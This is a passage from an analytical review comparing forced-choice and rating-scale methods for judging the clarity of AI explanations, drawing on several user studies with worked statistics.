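Choosing was less noisy than giving numbers in six of the seven tasks, but less noise alone doesn't make it more sensitive. If all the pairs within a task had the same true gap, these error rates would imply that choosing was about 61 per cent as noisy as giving numbers for circles, 66 per cent for piano notes, 80 per cent for spelling, 85 per cent for ages and 88 per cent for distances. Only circles and piano notes are clearly below the break-even point. These percentages are rough because the true gaps varied.

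Judging taglines is the closest of these tasks to judging explanations, since workers had to consider clarity as well as originality and relevance. Ratings did slightly better than choices on taglines in 2015, but in the 2014 version of the table choices did slightly better, with 29 per cent disagreement against 31 per cent for ratings. Neither result is strong evidence for one format over the other.

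Shah and colleagues also estimated the values of all the items in a task from the answers of five workers at a time. Numerical answers gave a slightly smaller squared error than comparisons for spelling mistakes (0.350 against 0.358). Comparisons gave a smaller error for piano notes (0.444 against 0.508) and a much smaller one for distances (0.168 against 0.330). Comparisons also recovered the order of the items better in all three tasks.

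The result for distances is surprisingly strong, given that choosing cut the noise so little. This may be partly because some people overestimate all distances, which adds noise when researchers average numbers from different people but doesn't affect anybody's choices. The data may also contain a mistake. The 2014 version gave the error for numbers as 46 per cent rather than 20, yet the results from groups of five workers are identical in both versions.

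Shah and colleagues proved that, given enough judgements, which format is better depends on the noise and the range of true scores, not on the number of items or judgements. Their theorem doesn't give a usable break-even point, because in the 2014 version the upper and lower limits on the error from choices differ by a factor of at least 400,000. They advise researchers to measure the noise in both formats first, using a few items with known answers. This is harder to do for clarity ratings than for ages or distances, because nobody knows the true clarity of an explanation.

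### Preference sliders against rating scales

*Comparing Rating Scales and Preference Judgements in Language Evaluation* (Belz and Kow, 2010) reports three pairs of experiments on computer-generated text. In one experiment of each pair, people rated one text at a time. In the other, they saw two texts and moved a slider towards the one they preferred, moving it further if the preference was stronger. The sliders showed no numbers, and people with no preference could leave the pointer in the middle and tick a box to confirm it.

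Readers in these experiments made their comparisons with a slider instead of a forced choice. A slider records how large a difference the reader perceives, so researchers can benefit from any reduction in noise that comparing brings without losing the 36 per cent of the information that a forced choice discards. The experiments are therefore a good test of whether comparing helps, but they don't show whether a forced choice would have done as well.

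The first pair of experiments used introductions to Wikipedia articles about people. The phrases referring to each person, such as a full name, a surname or "he", came from nine systems or the original human text. Linguistics students judged *clarity*, meaning how easy it was to tell who each phrase referred to, and *fluency*, meaning how well the phrases read. There were ten students and 300 trials in each format.

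The second pair used wind forecasts written for offshore oil rigs. Clarity meant how understandable a forecast was, which is close to what researchers want to know about explanations. The third pair used short descriptions, such as "the small blue fan", meant to pick out one picture from seven. A description was clear if somebody could easily use it to find the right picture.

Belz and Kow counted how many pairs of systems differed significantly in each format:

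| Texts and quality | Pairs of systems | Differences found with sliders | Differences found with ratings | Trials (sliders, ratings) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| References to people: clarity | 45 | 26 | 19 | 300, 300 |
| References to people: fluency | 45 | 24 | 27 | 300, 300 |
| Weather forecasts: clarity | 55 | 34 | 24 | 1,210, 484 |
| Weather forecasts: readability | 55 | 32 | 23 | 1,210, 484 |
| Picture descriptions: clarity | 28 | 19 | 7 | 3,136, 896 |
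| Picture descriptions: fluency | 28 | 22 | 15 | 3,136, 896 |

The sliders detected more differences in five of the six rows, but in four of those rows they also had far more trials. The *F ratio*, which compares the variation between systems with the variation within them, allows a rough correction for this, because the amount by which it exceeds 1 grows roughly in proportion to the number of trials.

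For the clarity of weather forecasts, the F ratio was 23.5 with ratings and 45.1 with sliders. If the ratings experiment had also had 1,210 trials, its F ratio would have been about 57, so the extra trials can account for the sliders' whole lead. The same is true of readability. For the clarity of picture descriptions, the ratings would have reached only about 20 with 3,136 trials, compared with 46.5 for the sliders, so the extra trials can't account for the whole lead there.

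People rated the picture descriptions on a bar labelled only "worst" at one end and "best" at the other, which put these ratings at a disadvantage because each person had to invent their own scale. Differences between raters accounted for about 9 per cent of the variation in clarity ratings, and differences between the systems for only 5 per cent. Labelling points along the bar might have narrowed the gap.

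The references to people allow the fairest comparison, since both formats had 300 trials. For clarity, the F ratio was 29.5 with sliders and 11.0 with ratings, which suggests that a researcher would need nearly three times as many ratings to match the sliders. For fluency, the ratio was higher with ratings (36.0 against 26.6). The students also repeated their judgements of clarity more consistently with sliders (0.69 against 0.53 on a scale from 0 to 1), but for fluency the two formats were about equal.

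Belz and Kow suspect that people find it hard to judge clarity from a single text. From the ratings alone, they might have concluded that the systems differed less in clarity than in fluency, but the slider comparisons showed similar numbers of differences in both. This is good evidence for using comparisons to judge clarity. However, people in this experiment always compared a system's text with the original Wikipedia article, which may have shown them who an unclear phrase was meant to refer to, and readers of an explanation rarely have an original to check it against.

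Jacobs and colleagues suggest that the low sensitivity of ratings may also explain their conflicting results for art. The 102 participants in the forced-choice experiment preferred human art to AI-generated art, but ratings from 250 participants didn't reliably show this preference. Alternatively, people may prefer human art only when they see the two kinds together, in which case a more sensitive rating scale wouldn't detect the preference.

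### Agreement between judges

Studies that compare formats often report how well judges agree. High agreement helps detect small differences, but other factors matter too, as *To Rate or Not To Rate* (Wolfert, Girard and colleagues, 2021) illustrates.

The study used videos of a computer-generated character who gestures while speaking. One of the models that produced the gestures was known to be much better than a second model and slightly better than a third. Each of 100 participants judged ten pairs of videos in both formats, in random order. In one format, they rated how human-like the character was on a five-point scale. In the other, they chose the more human-like of two videos or answered "equal".

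The average judgement of 12 people had a reliability of 0.77 with comparisons and 0.62 with ratings. By the standard formula for adding judges, about 25 raters would match the reliability of 12 people making comparisons. However, this measure of reliability counts differences in strictness as disagreement. If Ines gives two videos a 2 and a 3 while Paul gives them a 4 and a 5, the reliability of the ratings falls even though both rate the second video one point higher than the first.

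Both formats led to the same conclusions about the models. The study also estimated how much larger the best model's lead was over the poor model than over the good one. The estimate from ratings was about 5 standard errors from zero, and the estimate from comparisons was about 3.4. So although people agreed more when they compared videos, ratings distinguished a large gap from a small one more precisely. This makes sense if comparisons mostly record which model won rather than by how much.

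In *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments*, Minni, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked eight people how well captions described images. Each person rated ten captions and compared ten pairs of captions for different images and ten pairs for the same image. When the researchers turned the ratings into choices, two people agreed 85 per cent of the time. When people compared captions directly, agreement was 95 per cent for different images and 90 per cent for the same image.

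The 95 per cent agreement is partly due to the pairs being easy to judge. Their captions differed by an average of 2.57 points on a five-point scale in existing ratings from a larger group. Captions of the same image differed by only 1.16 points, less than the average difference of 1.39 between the ten captions that people rated. The 90 per cent agreement on these closer pairs is better evidence for forced-choice comparisons, although it comes from just eight people and ten pairs.

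Comparing seems to help most when two options are close in quality. *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*, a 2025 study, examined this with professional-style error marking rather than ratings. People agreed more about the top two systems when they compared both translations side by side than when they marked errors in one translation at a time. They agreed most when they marked errors in both translations side by side, so seeing the alternative may help even when people don't have to choose. For other pairs of systems, the ranking of the formats by agreement varied between languages.

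The largest matched study, *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (Zhao, Lin and colleagues, 2026), used Chinese paintings and 15 experts, five for each of three kinds of painting. Each expert rated 50 paintings on five qualities, such as composition and brush technique, and two days later compared 612 pairs of those paintings on the same qualities, with ties allowed. The experts' rankings agreed more when they came from comparisons than from ratings (0.795 against 0.697 on a scale from 0 to 1).

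However, each expert's ranking on one quality came from either 612 comparisons or only 50 ratings. To make the formats more comparable, Zhao and colleagues used the ratings to predict the result of each of the 612 pairs. Agreement beyond chance was then 0.31 for ratings and 0.37 for comparisons, so the 50 ratings did almost as well as the 612 comparisons on this measure. The experts had also studied and rated every painting before comparing them, and that practice may have improved their comparisons.

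### Agreement and accuracy

Judges can agree and still be wrong. If they all pick the longer explanation because it looks more thorough, the study will easily detect a difference that has nothing to do with clarity. The counts of significant differences in Belz and Kow's experiments have the same limitation, because a shared bias can make a difference significant.

Of these matched studies, only the one by Shah and colleagues tested accuracy directly, using five tasks with known answers, and its results mostly favour forced choices.

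Minni and colleagues compared their participants' judgments with existing ratings of the same captions. Choices derived from participants' ratings matched the order of the existing ratings 90 per cent of the time. Direct choices matched it 98 per cent of the time for captions of different images and 95 per cent for captions of the same image. These figures measure agreement with a larger group of people, so they would not reveal any bias that both groups share.

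The researchers also trained one model to predict ratings and another to predict choices. The model trained on ratings did slightly better, with a rank correlation with human ratings of 0.811 against 0.800, and it picked the better of two captions for an image 85.7 per cent of the time against 84.6. Instead of asking people to choose, they derived the choices in the training data from the existing ratings by recording which caption had the higher average. The experiment therefore shows that discarding the size of each difference reduced accuracy slightly, but it could not capture any benefit from direct choices being less noisy.

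In *Which Method(s) to Pick when Evaluating Large Language Models with Humans?*, Popp, Keck and colleagues compared several formats for judging eight texts by four language models. Participants judged the texts on ten qualities, including honesty and comprehensibility. To check accuracy, the researchers used a program to measure how close each text was in meaning to a reference answer. The overall ranking from ratings matched this measure slightly better than the ranking from choices did.

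This is weak evidence that ratings are more accurate. A text can resemble the reference answer and still be hard to understand. The researchers had also used the same similarity measure to select the four worst texts, so any format that identified those texts as bad was likely to agree with the measure. All the formats ranked GPT-4 first but disagreed about the order of the other models. With only five people per format, chance could easily explain that disagreement.

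### Time and cost

In a study by Popp and colleagues, participants needed an average of 26 minutes to rate the eight texts and 61 minutes to compare all 28 pairs. The comparisons took longer because they required 280 answers instead of 80, although each answer took about 13 seconds rather than 20. Three of the five people who compared pairs found the work tedious or exhausting, and some began to skim the texts.

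They also estimated how many people a full study would need to tell the eight texts apart. At 12 euros an hour, 13 people giving ratings would cost about 69 euros, while 187 people making choices would cost about 2,297 euros. The difference in time is believable, but the difference in the number of people is much larger than the theory suggests. Estimates from five people per format are too uncertain to base a budget on.

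The time needed to compare every pair, or even half of them, grows quickly with the number of items. The experts on Chinese painting spent about 7 hours in total on ratings and 108 hours on comparisons, or about half an hour and 7 hours per expert. Rankings from three experts' ratings had an average correlation of 0.91 with the ranking from all five experts' ratings, while rankings from one expert's comparisons had a correlation of 0.86 with the ranking from all five experts' comparisons. The three experts' ratings had the higher correlation and took only about a fifth of the time, though Zhao and colleagues describe the two results as comparable. For a similar reason, Wolfert and colleagues recommend ratings when a study has more than three conditions.

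A study of just two explanations doesn't have this problem. If choices and ratings are equally noisy, it needs about 1.57 times as many choices as rated pairs to detect the same difference. Choosing therefore saves time only if one choice takes less than about 64 per cent of the time needed to rate both explanations.

| What people judged | Time for one choice, as a share of the time for two ratings |
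|---|---|
| Ages | 44% |
| Image captions | 47% |
| Piano notes | 49% |
| Areas of circles | 54% |
| Images for a search | 57% |
| Distances | 58% |
| Spelling mistakes | 60% |
| Chinese paintings | 63% |
| Taglines | 73% |
| Gestures | 81% |

(For the seven tasks that Shah and colleagues used, these figures assume that people gave one answer for every two items.)

Choices were quick enough to take less total time than ratings in eight of the ten cases, though only barely for the paintings. In the gesture study, a choice took 25 seconds and a pair of ratings took 31, so 194 choices would take about 81 minutes of participants' time, while 122 rated pairs would take about 63. This comparison may still favor choices, because participants could play both videos at once when choosing but not when rating.

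When explanations are longer, people spend most of their time reading, and both formats require them to read both texts. Suppose that reading the two telephone explanations takes 30 seconds, making a choice takes another 5 and giving two ratings takes another 10. Choosing then takes 35 seconds in total and rating takes 40, so choosing takes 88 per cent as long. For the time saved to make choosing worthwhile, it would have to reduce the noise to about 85 per cent of its level under rating.

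## One set of explanations judged both ways

Rossberg and colleagues had one group of people rate a set of explanations and another group choose between the same explanations in pairs. Only the choices produced a clear winner. Rossberg and colleagues treat the choices as the stronger evidence, partly because they regard forced choice as the more sensitive format. Their figures support this view somewhat for the telephone explanations, but very little for a second set based on medical records.

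### Scoring the features

The study assumed that people can't follow an explanation if they don't understand the features it cites. To find out which features people understand, it used the Feature Understandability Scale, which Rossberg and colleagues had introduced a year earlier. They drafted items from earlier research and revised them with six experts, two very small focus groups and a pilot study of 89 people. Then 1,440 people each rated three of nine features from medicine, lending and hiring. Rossberg and colleagues used half of these answers to shorten the draft scale and the other half to check the shortened version.

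Most of the items, such as "I know what this feature measures", concern what a feature means and how it is measured. The last three, which are the same for numerical and categorical features, concern whether the feature should be used to predict the outcome, whether it is important and whether it is fair to use it. People answered these three differently from the rest, and a model that treated all the items as measures of one quality fitted badly.

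Rossberg and colleagues argue that understanding a feature includes seeing why a model would use it. This is reasonable up to a point, but people can understand a feature and still object to it. One focus group discussed this, using postcodes in mortgage decisions as an example. The researchers decided that fairness was separate from understanding and left the group's suggestion out, yet the final scale includes "I think it is fair that the feature influences the outcome". Someone who knows what a postcode is could rate it 5 on every item about meaning and 1 on fairness.

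A feature can therefore get a high score partly because people think it ought to matter. For example, almost anyone can see why high monthly charges would drive a customer away. If people later prefer an explanation that cites those charges, they may be responding to how sensible the reason sounds as well as how clear it is.

### Two sets of explanations

For the 2026 study, about 30 people rated each feature for understandability. Average scores ran from 3.52 to 4.52 for the telephone data and from 2.94 to 4.00 for the medical data. In each dataset, Rossberg and colleagues kept the features most useful for prediction (nine for telephone customers, eight for medical records) and then picked the five with the highest understandability scores. They picked another five for their usefulness alone, and trained one model on each set of five.

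In the telephone data, the more understandable features produced the charges explanation and the others the tenure explanation. In the medical data, both sets included height, gender and haemoglobin. The more understandable set added age and weight, while the other added serum creatinine (a waste product that doctors measure to check the kidneys) and "Gtp" (a liver enzyme).

The average understandability score was only 0.20 points higher for the first set in the telephone data and 0.25 points higher in the medical data. These averages understate the contrast because the sets share some features. Among the features that differ, the gap is about 0.33 points for the telephone data and 0.63 for the medical data. So if understandable features make explanations clearer, the medical pairs should differ more in clarity.

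Rossberg and colleagues generated two explanations for each of ten cases per dataset, one from each set of features, for 40 in all. They assigned 126 people to either rating or choosing, and excluded three who didn't speak English and four whose response times were far from the rest. That left 59 raters and 60 choosers. In each dataset, each rater scored both explanations for two cases, and each chooser picked the explanation she understood better for each of five cases.

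### The results

The raters used the ten statements adapted from Vilone and Longo's questionnaire. Each statement had five possible answers, so total scores could range from 10 to 50.

| | Telephone data | Medical data |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating, more understandable features | 29.55 | 31.16 |
| Average rating, other features | 28.52 | 31.08 |
| Difference (95% interval) | 1.03 (−0.45 to 2.51) | 0.08 (−0.80 to 0.97) |
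| p-value of the difference | 0.171 | 0.851 |
| Choices for the more understandable features | 185 of 300 (62%) | 200 of 300 (67%) |
| Estimated share for a typical person (95% interval) | 64.5% (55.3 to 72.8) | 71.6% (59.3 to 81.3) |

The choices differed clearly from an even split in both datasets (p = 0.002 for telephone customers and p < 0.001 for medical records). The preference was fairly consistent across cases. The more understandable features lost in only one of the ten telephone cases and, narrowly, in two of the ten medical ones.

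It's odd that the medical data had the larger preference but almost no difference in ratings. The gap between 62 and 67 per cent could easily be chance, so the order of the two preferences doesn't mean much. But a two-to-one preference in one group needs some explanation when the other group's ratings differed by only 0.08 points.

### Strict and generous raters

One possible reason is that the raters disagreed too much about what the numbers meant. Stable differences between people accounted for 55 per cent of the remaining variation in the telephone ratings and 80 per cent in the medical ratings. A strict rater and a generous one might have differed by 15 points or more on the same explanation, which makes a one-point difference seem impossible to detect.

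But every rater scored both kinds of explanation, so stable differences between raters cancel, and the standard errors confirm this. The part of the telephone ratings that didn't come from stable differences between people had a standard deviation of 5.78, and there were 118 pairs of ratings. The standard error of the difference should then be

$$5.78 \times \sqrt{\frac{2}{118}} = 0.75$$

This is exactly the figure Rossberg and colleagues report, and its calculation doesn't use the spread between people. For the medical data, the same calculation with a standard deviation of 3.46 gives 0.45, which also matches. If 236 different people had each rated one telephone explanation, the standard error would have been about 1.18, so the study's design had already removed the problem that the high percentages seem to reveal.

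The average scores were close to the midpoint of 30, which left plenty of room for a clearer explanation to score higher.

### What the ratings would predict

Rossberg and colleagues didn't convert one result into the other, but Thurstone's model makes it possible to do so roughly from their figures. Suppose that a person who chooses between two explanations forms the same impressions as a person who rates them, with the same noise, and picks the one with the higher impression. If the average ratings differ by *g* points and the noise on each rating has a standard deviation of *s*, the expected share of choices for the better explanation is

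$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{g}{s\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

This is $\Phi(1.03/8.17)$, or about 55 per cent, for the telephone data and $\Phi(0.08/4.89)$, or about 51 per cent, for the medical data. The true gaps may be larger than the observed ones, so we can repeat the calculation with the upper ends of their confidence intervals, 2.51 and 0.97 points.

| | Telephone data | Medical data |
|---|---|---|
| Share expected from the observed rating gap | 55% | 51% |
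| Share expected from the upper limit of the gap | 62% | 58% |
| Actual share of choices | 62% | 67% |

(The right comparison is with the actual shares, not the slightly higher ones for a typical person. The noise in the ratings includes any differences between people in which explanation they favour, so the formula predicts an average over everyone.)

The telephone results are compatible. The share expected from the ratings and the actual share differ by only a little over one standard error, allowing for chance in both groups. The ratings also leaned the same way as the choices. Only one result was statistically significant, but that doesn't show that the two formats disagreed, because with somewhat different samples both might have been significant, or neither.

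The medical results are harder to reconcile. They differ by about 2.5 standard errors, and even the upper limit of the rating gap predicts a much weaker preference than the choosers showed.

This calculation assumes that the noise follows a bell curve of equal width for both explanations, that the total score and the question "which do you understand better?" measure the same quality, and that a chooser's noise on one explanation is unrelated to her noise on the other. The last assumption is doubtful here, because the two texts follow the same template, describe the same case and share two or three of their five features. If the correlation were about 0.8, the telephone gap of 1.03 points would predict the 62 per cent that the choosers gave. With the same correlation, the observed medical gap would still predict less than 52 per cent, and only a true gap at the very top of its interval would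 predict 67 per cent.

### Is forced choice simply more sensitive?

If choosing is less noisy than rating, the same difference in clarity produces a more lopsided split. For the telephone data, the noise in choosing would have to be about 42 per cent of the noise in rating for the observed rating gaps to produce the actual choices. The biggest reduction in the tasks Shah and colleagues studied was to about 61 per cent, for judging the areas of circles. So 42 per cent would be unusually low, but the estimates are too uncertain to rule it out.

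For the medical data, the noise in choosing would have to be 4 per cent of the noise in rating, which isn't believable. Even if the true rating gap were at its upper limit, the noise in choosing would have to be about 46 per cent of the noise in rating.

The medical ratings were also less noisy than the telephone ratings. If noise were hiding a real difference, the telephone difference should have been harder to detect than the medical one, but it was easier to detect.

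Rossberg and colleagues also mention their small sample. There were 300 choices in each dataset and only 118 pairs of ratings, but neither group had much of an advantage. A choice records less than a pair of ratings, and each person made five choices, so the 300 choices were worth roughly 95 to 115 pairs of ratings.

The formula can also convert choices into ratings. If the ratings had measured the same quality as the choices, with the same noise, a 62 per cent preference in the telephone data would correspond to a rating gap of about 2.4 points, which the study would have had about a 90 per cent chance of detecting. A 67 per cent preference in the medical data would correspond to about 2.1 points, which the study would almost certainly have detected. If choosing is half as noisy as rating, these gaps halve, and the chances of detecting them drop to about 37 per cent for the telephone data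 and 65 per cent for the medical data. Low power combined with less noisy choices could therefore easily explain the telephone result, but it is a poor explanation of a medical gap as small as 0.08.

### Ten statements against one question

The two groups also answered different questions. The choosers said which explanation they understood better. Only four of the ten statements the raters saw are plainly about understanding. They concern whether the explanation has an unclear structure, took a long time to understand, is incomprehensible or required outside help. Others concern whether the reader learned something, whether the information is useful, whether the explanation is interesting and whether the model will be accurate.

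An explanation can be better on some of these qualities and worse on others, particularly in medicine. One that cites serum creatinine is harder to follow than one that cites age and weight, but it may teach the reader something, hold her interest and make the model look expert. Suppose she gives the plainer explanation half a point more on each of the four statements about clarity, and the technical one half a point more on each of learning, usefulness, interest and accuracy. The totals would be equal, but if asked which one she understands better, she would pick the plainer one without hesitation.

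This would explain why the medical data showed the larger preference but the smaller rating gap. Rossberg and colleagues similarly suggest that people may prefer technical terms in medical explanations because the terms make the model seem proficient. They analysed only the total scores, so the idea is untested, but they could test it with their existing data. If it is right, explanations with age and weight should score higher on the four statements about clarity, and those with creatinine and Gtp should score higher on some of the others.

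Another result suggests that the totals measure something besides clarity. The same raters scored the medical explanations about two points higher on average than the telephone ones, even though medical features had received lower understandability scores. Rossberg and colleagues warn that different people rated the features of each dataset. The two-point difference could also be partly chance. Still, an explanation full of laboratory values shouldn't score higher than one about contracts and bills if the scale measures how easy they are to understand.

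Rossberg and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has validated their scale. Vilone and Longo reported in *Development of a Human-Centred Psychometric Test for the Evaluation of Explanations* that the parent questionnaire was valid and reliable, but it had twelve items, and their finding may not hold for the adapted ten-item version. An unvalidated scale can be noisy or measure the wrong thing. The second fault seems more likely, because each person answered consistently in the medical data, so the noise was modest. Differences between respondents accounted for 80 per cent of the variation, while which case the explanation described accounted for less than 1 per cent.

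### Seeing the pair together

The remaining candidate is joint evaluation. The choosers saw both explanations side by side, and the plainer one could have made the technical terms in the other look worse.

This probably contributed, but two details make it less likely to be the main cause. First, the raters could also compare explanations, because each of them scored both explanations of the same case and could remember the first while scoring the second. Second, a comparison does more to expose a half-familiar word like "tenure" than an unknown abbreviation like "Gtp", so joint evaluation should have widened the gap between ratings and choices more in the telephone data than in the medical data.

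The study can't fully separate these accounts, because raters and choosers answered different questions, in different formats, with different screen layouts. The content of the ten statements seems the best explanation for the medical data, mostly because it is the only account that predicts a smaller rating gap where the jargon is worse. Chance alone may explain the telephone data.

Having the same people do both tasks with the same question would narrow this down. *Evaluating Human-LLM Alignment on Visualization Preference* (2026) comes close to this design, but with charts instead of explanations. Ten volunteers looked at 24 pairs of charts. For each pair, they first saw the charts one after the other and rated their readability, precision and aesthetics. They then saw the charts side by side and chose one or declared them equal. A researcher can check whether each person chose the chart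 they had rated more readable and, if not, whether they had rated the chosen chart more attractive. Because the same people did both tasks, any disagreement between ratings and choices can't come from differences between groups of people. The fixed order is a weakness, since someone who has just rated one chart 4 and the other 3 may feel bound to choose the higher-rated one.

### When ratings and choices agreed

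In *iLLuMinaTE*, Swamy, Romano and colleagues (2024) collected both understandability ratings and forced-choice comparisons of explanations for students, and the two agreed. A model predicted whether a student would pass or fail an online course. Standard methods then identified the behaviour behind the prediction, and a language model turned their output into written feedback with a chart and advice for the coming weeks. The study compared this feedback with a plainer presentation of the same output, in which a template text listed features under names like "StdTimeBetweenSessions".

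The participants were 114 students, who imagined that the feedback was about their own work. They saw four explanations at a time, three from the new system and one baseline, and picked the one they preferred. Then they rated all four from 1 to 5 on usefulness, trustworthiness, actionability, completeness and conciseness.

Students picked one of the new explanations 89.52 per cent of the time, but three of the four options were new, so random picking would have produced 75 per cent. The Bradley-Terry model extends to sets of four, with each option's chance of winning proportional to $e$ raised to its score. If the three new explanations were equally good, dividing their combined odds of 8.5 to 1 by three gives each one odds of about 2.8 to 1 against the baseline. A single new explanation would then beat the baseline about 74 per cent of the time in a choice between the two. This is a strong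 preference, but not enormously stronger than the 67 per cent in the medical data.

The ratings differed far more than in the study by Rossberg and colleagues, although the preferences were fairly similar. One of the new types of explanation averaged 4.18 for usefulness and the baseline averaged 3.59, a gap of 0.59 points on a single item. The telephone gap of 1.03 points over ten items is about 0.10 points per item, and the medical gap is less than 0.01 points per item.

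Part of the reason may be that the usefulness item was close to what students cared about when they chose. The item was about whether the explanation helped them understand the prediction, and students ranked usefulness as the most important of the five criteria. Swamy and colleagues also reported each criterion separately, so a loss on one couldn't cancel out a gain on another.

However, the procedure made the ratings likely to agree with the choices. Students chose a favourite and wrote down their reasons before rating all four explanations in the same grid, and few people would then give their favourite a lower score than its rivals. The shared grid also means that the ratings can't show how students would have rated an explanation they saw on its own, as they would on a real course.

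## Do ratings and choices agree with tests of understanding?

The people who judged the telephone explanations never had to predict what the model would do with another customer. Most choices went to the charges explanation, but nobody knows whether people would have learned more from it. To find out, a study has to collect judgements of explanations and also test what people can do with them. In the studies that have done both, the judgements did not reliably match the test results, though some of this evidence is weaker than it looks.

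### Ratings beside predictions

Hase and Bansal tested 32 students who had taken a course in computer science or statistics, and collected 2,166 predictions from them. One model labelled film reviews as positive or negative, and another used census records to predict whether somebody earned more than $50,000 a year.

Each student worked with one of five kinds of explanation at a time. LIME lists the features that matter most near a particular case, with a weight for each. Anchor gives a rule that almost guarantees the prediction, such as the presence of a certain word. The prototype method shows the most similar case from a stored set, and the decision-boundary method edits the case step by step until the prediction flips. The composite explanation combines all four.

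In the forward test, students studied 16 cases with the model's outputs, then predicted its outputs for new cases. They then reviewed the same 16 cases with explanations and predicted again. In the counterfactual test, they predicted the model's outputs for edited cases, first without seeing explanations of the original cases and then after seeing them. While reading the explanations, they answered the question "Does this explanation show me why the system thought what it did?" on a scale from 1 to 7.

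| Explanation | Reviews: rating | Reviews: change in accuracy | Census: rating | Census: change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 4.78 | +1.0 | 5.36 | +11.3 |
| Anchor | 3.86 | +1.7 | 4.99 | +5.0 |
| Prototype | 4.45 | +3.7 | 4.20 | +1.7 |
| Decision boundary | 3.85 | −1.9 | 4.61 | +5.3 |
| Composite | 4.47 | +3.8 | 5.10 | +0.3 |

(The changes are in percentage points, from a starting accuracy of about 63 per cent on reviews and 71 per cent on census records.)

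Only LIME on census records produced a clear gain (p = 0.014), and it also had the highest rating in the table. A researcher who had gone by ratings alone would have picked the right method there. But she would also have picked LIME for film reviews, where it raised accuracy by one point, and put the composite second for census records, where it did almost nothing. (Even LIME's success isn't certain. With ten comparisons, chance would produce at least one result that clear about 13 per cent of the time.)

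Across the five methods, the correlation between average rating and change in accuracy is about 0.5 for each model, but with only five methods, a correlation that large would arise by chance more than a third of the time.

Hase and Bansal compared ratings with individual answers on the counterfactual test to see whether students who rated an explanation higher were more likely to be right about that case. A rating of 5 rather than 4 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points on film reviews, and between −2.6 and +5.3 on census records. They found no evidence that ratings predicted success, but they say they have not ruled out a link.

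Caution is justified because the 640 answers about film reviews weren't enough to show whether higher ratings went with usefully higher accuracy, lower accuracy or no difference. If each extra point on the scale added 5 percentage points of accuracy, an explanation rated 6 would go with about 20 percentage points more accuracy than one rated 2, which is nearly twice the largest gain in the table. If each point instead lowered accuracy by 3 percentage points, the same difference in rating would go with a drop of about 12.

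The analysis also compares ratings with whether a student was right after reading the explanation, not with whether she had improved. A student may give a high rating because the case was easy, which would link high ratings to correct answers even if the explanation had taught her nothing. However, individual ratings and right-or-wrong answers are very noisy, so a method's average rating may be a better guide than any single rating.

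One of their test cases shows how a reader could understand an explanation and still fail the test. The model had labelled a review of a "bittersweet" film as positive. When the review was edited to call the film "teary", with a few other words changed, the model switched to negative. Anchor's whole explanation of the original label was the word "bittersweet". That is easy to follow, but it doesn't help a reader predict what the model will do once the word is gone. Across all the explanation methods, students who had seen explanations got only 7 of 13 answers to this item right.

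### When both formats pick the same favourite

Forced choices might agree with tests of understanding better than ratings do. For *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) collected both ratings and choices from the same people. Participants looked at 24 photographs of meals and decided whether fat made up more than a given share of the nutrients. A simulated AI recommended answers, three-quarters of which were right, and explained them in one of two ways. Example-based explanations showed four similar plates from the same category. Rule-based explanations listed the main ingredients that the AI had recognised.

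Sixty-five people used both kinds, rated them along the way and chose between them at the end.

| | Rule-based | Example-based |
|---|---|---|
| Trust (1 to 5) | 3.68 | 3.44 |
| Helpfulness (1 to 5) | 3.92 | 3.65 |
| Chosen as more trustworthy | 65% | 35% |
| Chosen as more helpful | 68% | 32% |
| Preferred overall | 63% | 37% |
| Right answers when the AI was right | 81% | 78% |
| Right answers when the AI was wrong | 48% | 63% |

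In both ratings and forced choices, people preferred the explanations with which they caught fewer of the AI's errors (p = 0.01). Switching formats would not have helped, because both recorded the same misleading preference. Buçinca and colleagues repeated the experiment and got the same main results.

Examples could help people notice when the AI is wrong. In one case it mistook churros with chocolate for sweet potato fries with barbecue sauce, and a few photographs of fries beside the churros make the mistake easy to see. When the AI was right, the two kinds of explanation did about equally well. It was right three times out of four, so overall accuracy works out at about 73 per cent with rules and 74 per cent with examples. Those overall figures don't show the difference between rules and examples when the AI was wrong.

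This result may be a little less damaging to questions about understanding than to questions about trust. Participants also rated the statement "I understand how the AI made this recommendation", and those ratings did not differ between the two kinds of explanation (p = 0.51). So rated understanding didn't favour the worse explanations, but it also didn't reflect the 15-point difference in catching errors. Participants also chose which AI they understood better, but Buçinca and colleagues report only the choices about trust, helpfulness and overall preference. The closest match to their finding is in the study of simulated rescue workers, where people liked accounts of the wrong strategy about as much as accurate ones but made far worse predictions after seeing the wrong ones.

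### Good for the group, bad for the person

Preferences can be right on average and still mislead about individuals. In *Towards Balancing Preference and Performance through Adaptive Personalized Explainability* (Silva, Schrum and colleagues, 2025), 30 people directed a simulated self-driving car through a city full of roadblocks. At each junction, an assistant suggested a turn and justified it with a sentence, a highlighted picture or a decision tree. About 30 per cent of the suggestions were wrong. Participants had learned to recognise the wrong ones by an irrelevant reason in the explanation, such as the weather.

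People liked the sentences best, and they followed wrong advice less often with sentences than with highlighted pictures (p = 0.002), so the most popular format would have been a good choice. But when Silva and colleagues grouped participants by favourite format, they found no sign that people did best with the one they liked. Decision trees ranked last and took the longest to read, yet people made the fewest consecutive mistakes with them.

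The first experiment is weak evidence because it split only 30 people into three groups. A second experiment, with 60 people, is better evidence. One version of the assistant mostly gave people the formats they had said they wanted, while another also considered which formats they had made mistakes with. People accepted more wrong advice from the version that used preference alone (p = 0.02), and they also gave it more positive feedback during the drive.

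Averages over many people probably work better than individual judgments because personal tastes partly cancel, so the average depends more on the explanations themselves. If so, a company can learn something from the share of customers who prefer the tenure explanation, but it shouldn't assume that each customer understands her own favourite best.

The same problem occurs with professionals. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026) collected 3,735 case reviews from 37 people, some of whom were fraud analysts. They compared eight versions of Shapley values, which SHAP calculates to divide credit for a prediction among the model's features. The versions differ in what they substitute for a feature when calculating its contribution. Everything else on the screen stayed the same. For each case, reviewers decided whether it was a risk, rated their confidence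 as weak, moderate or strong, and marked the explanation as clear or confusing.

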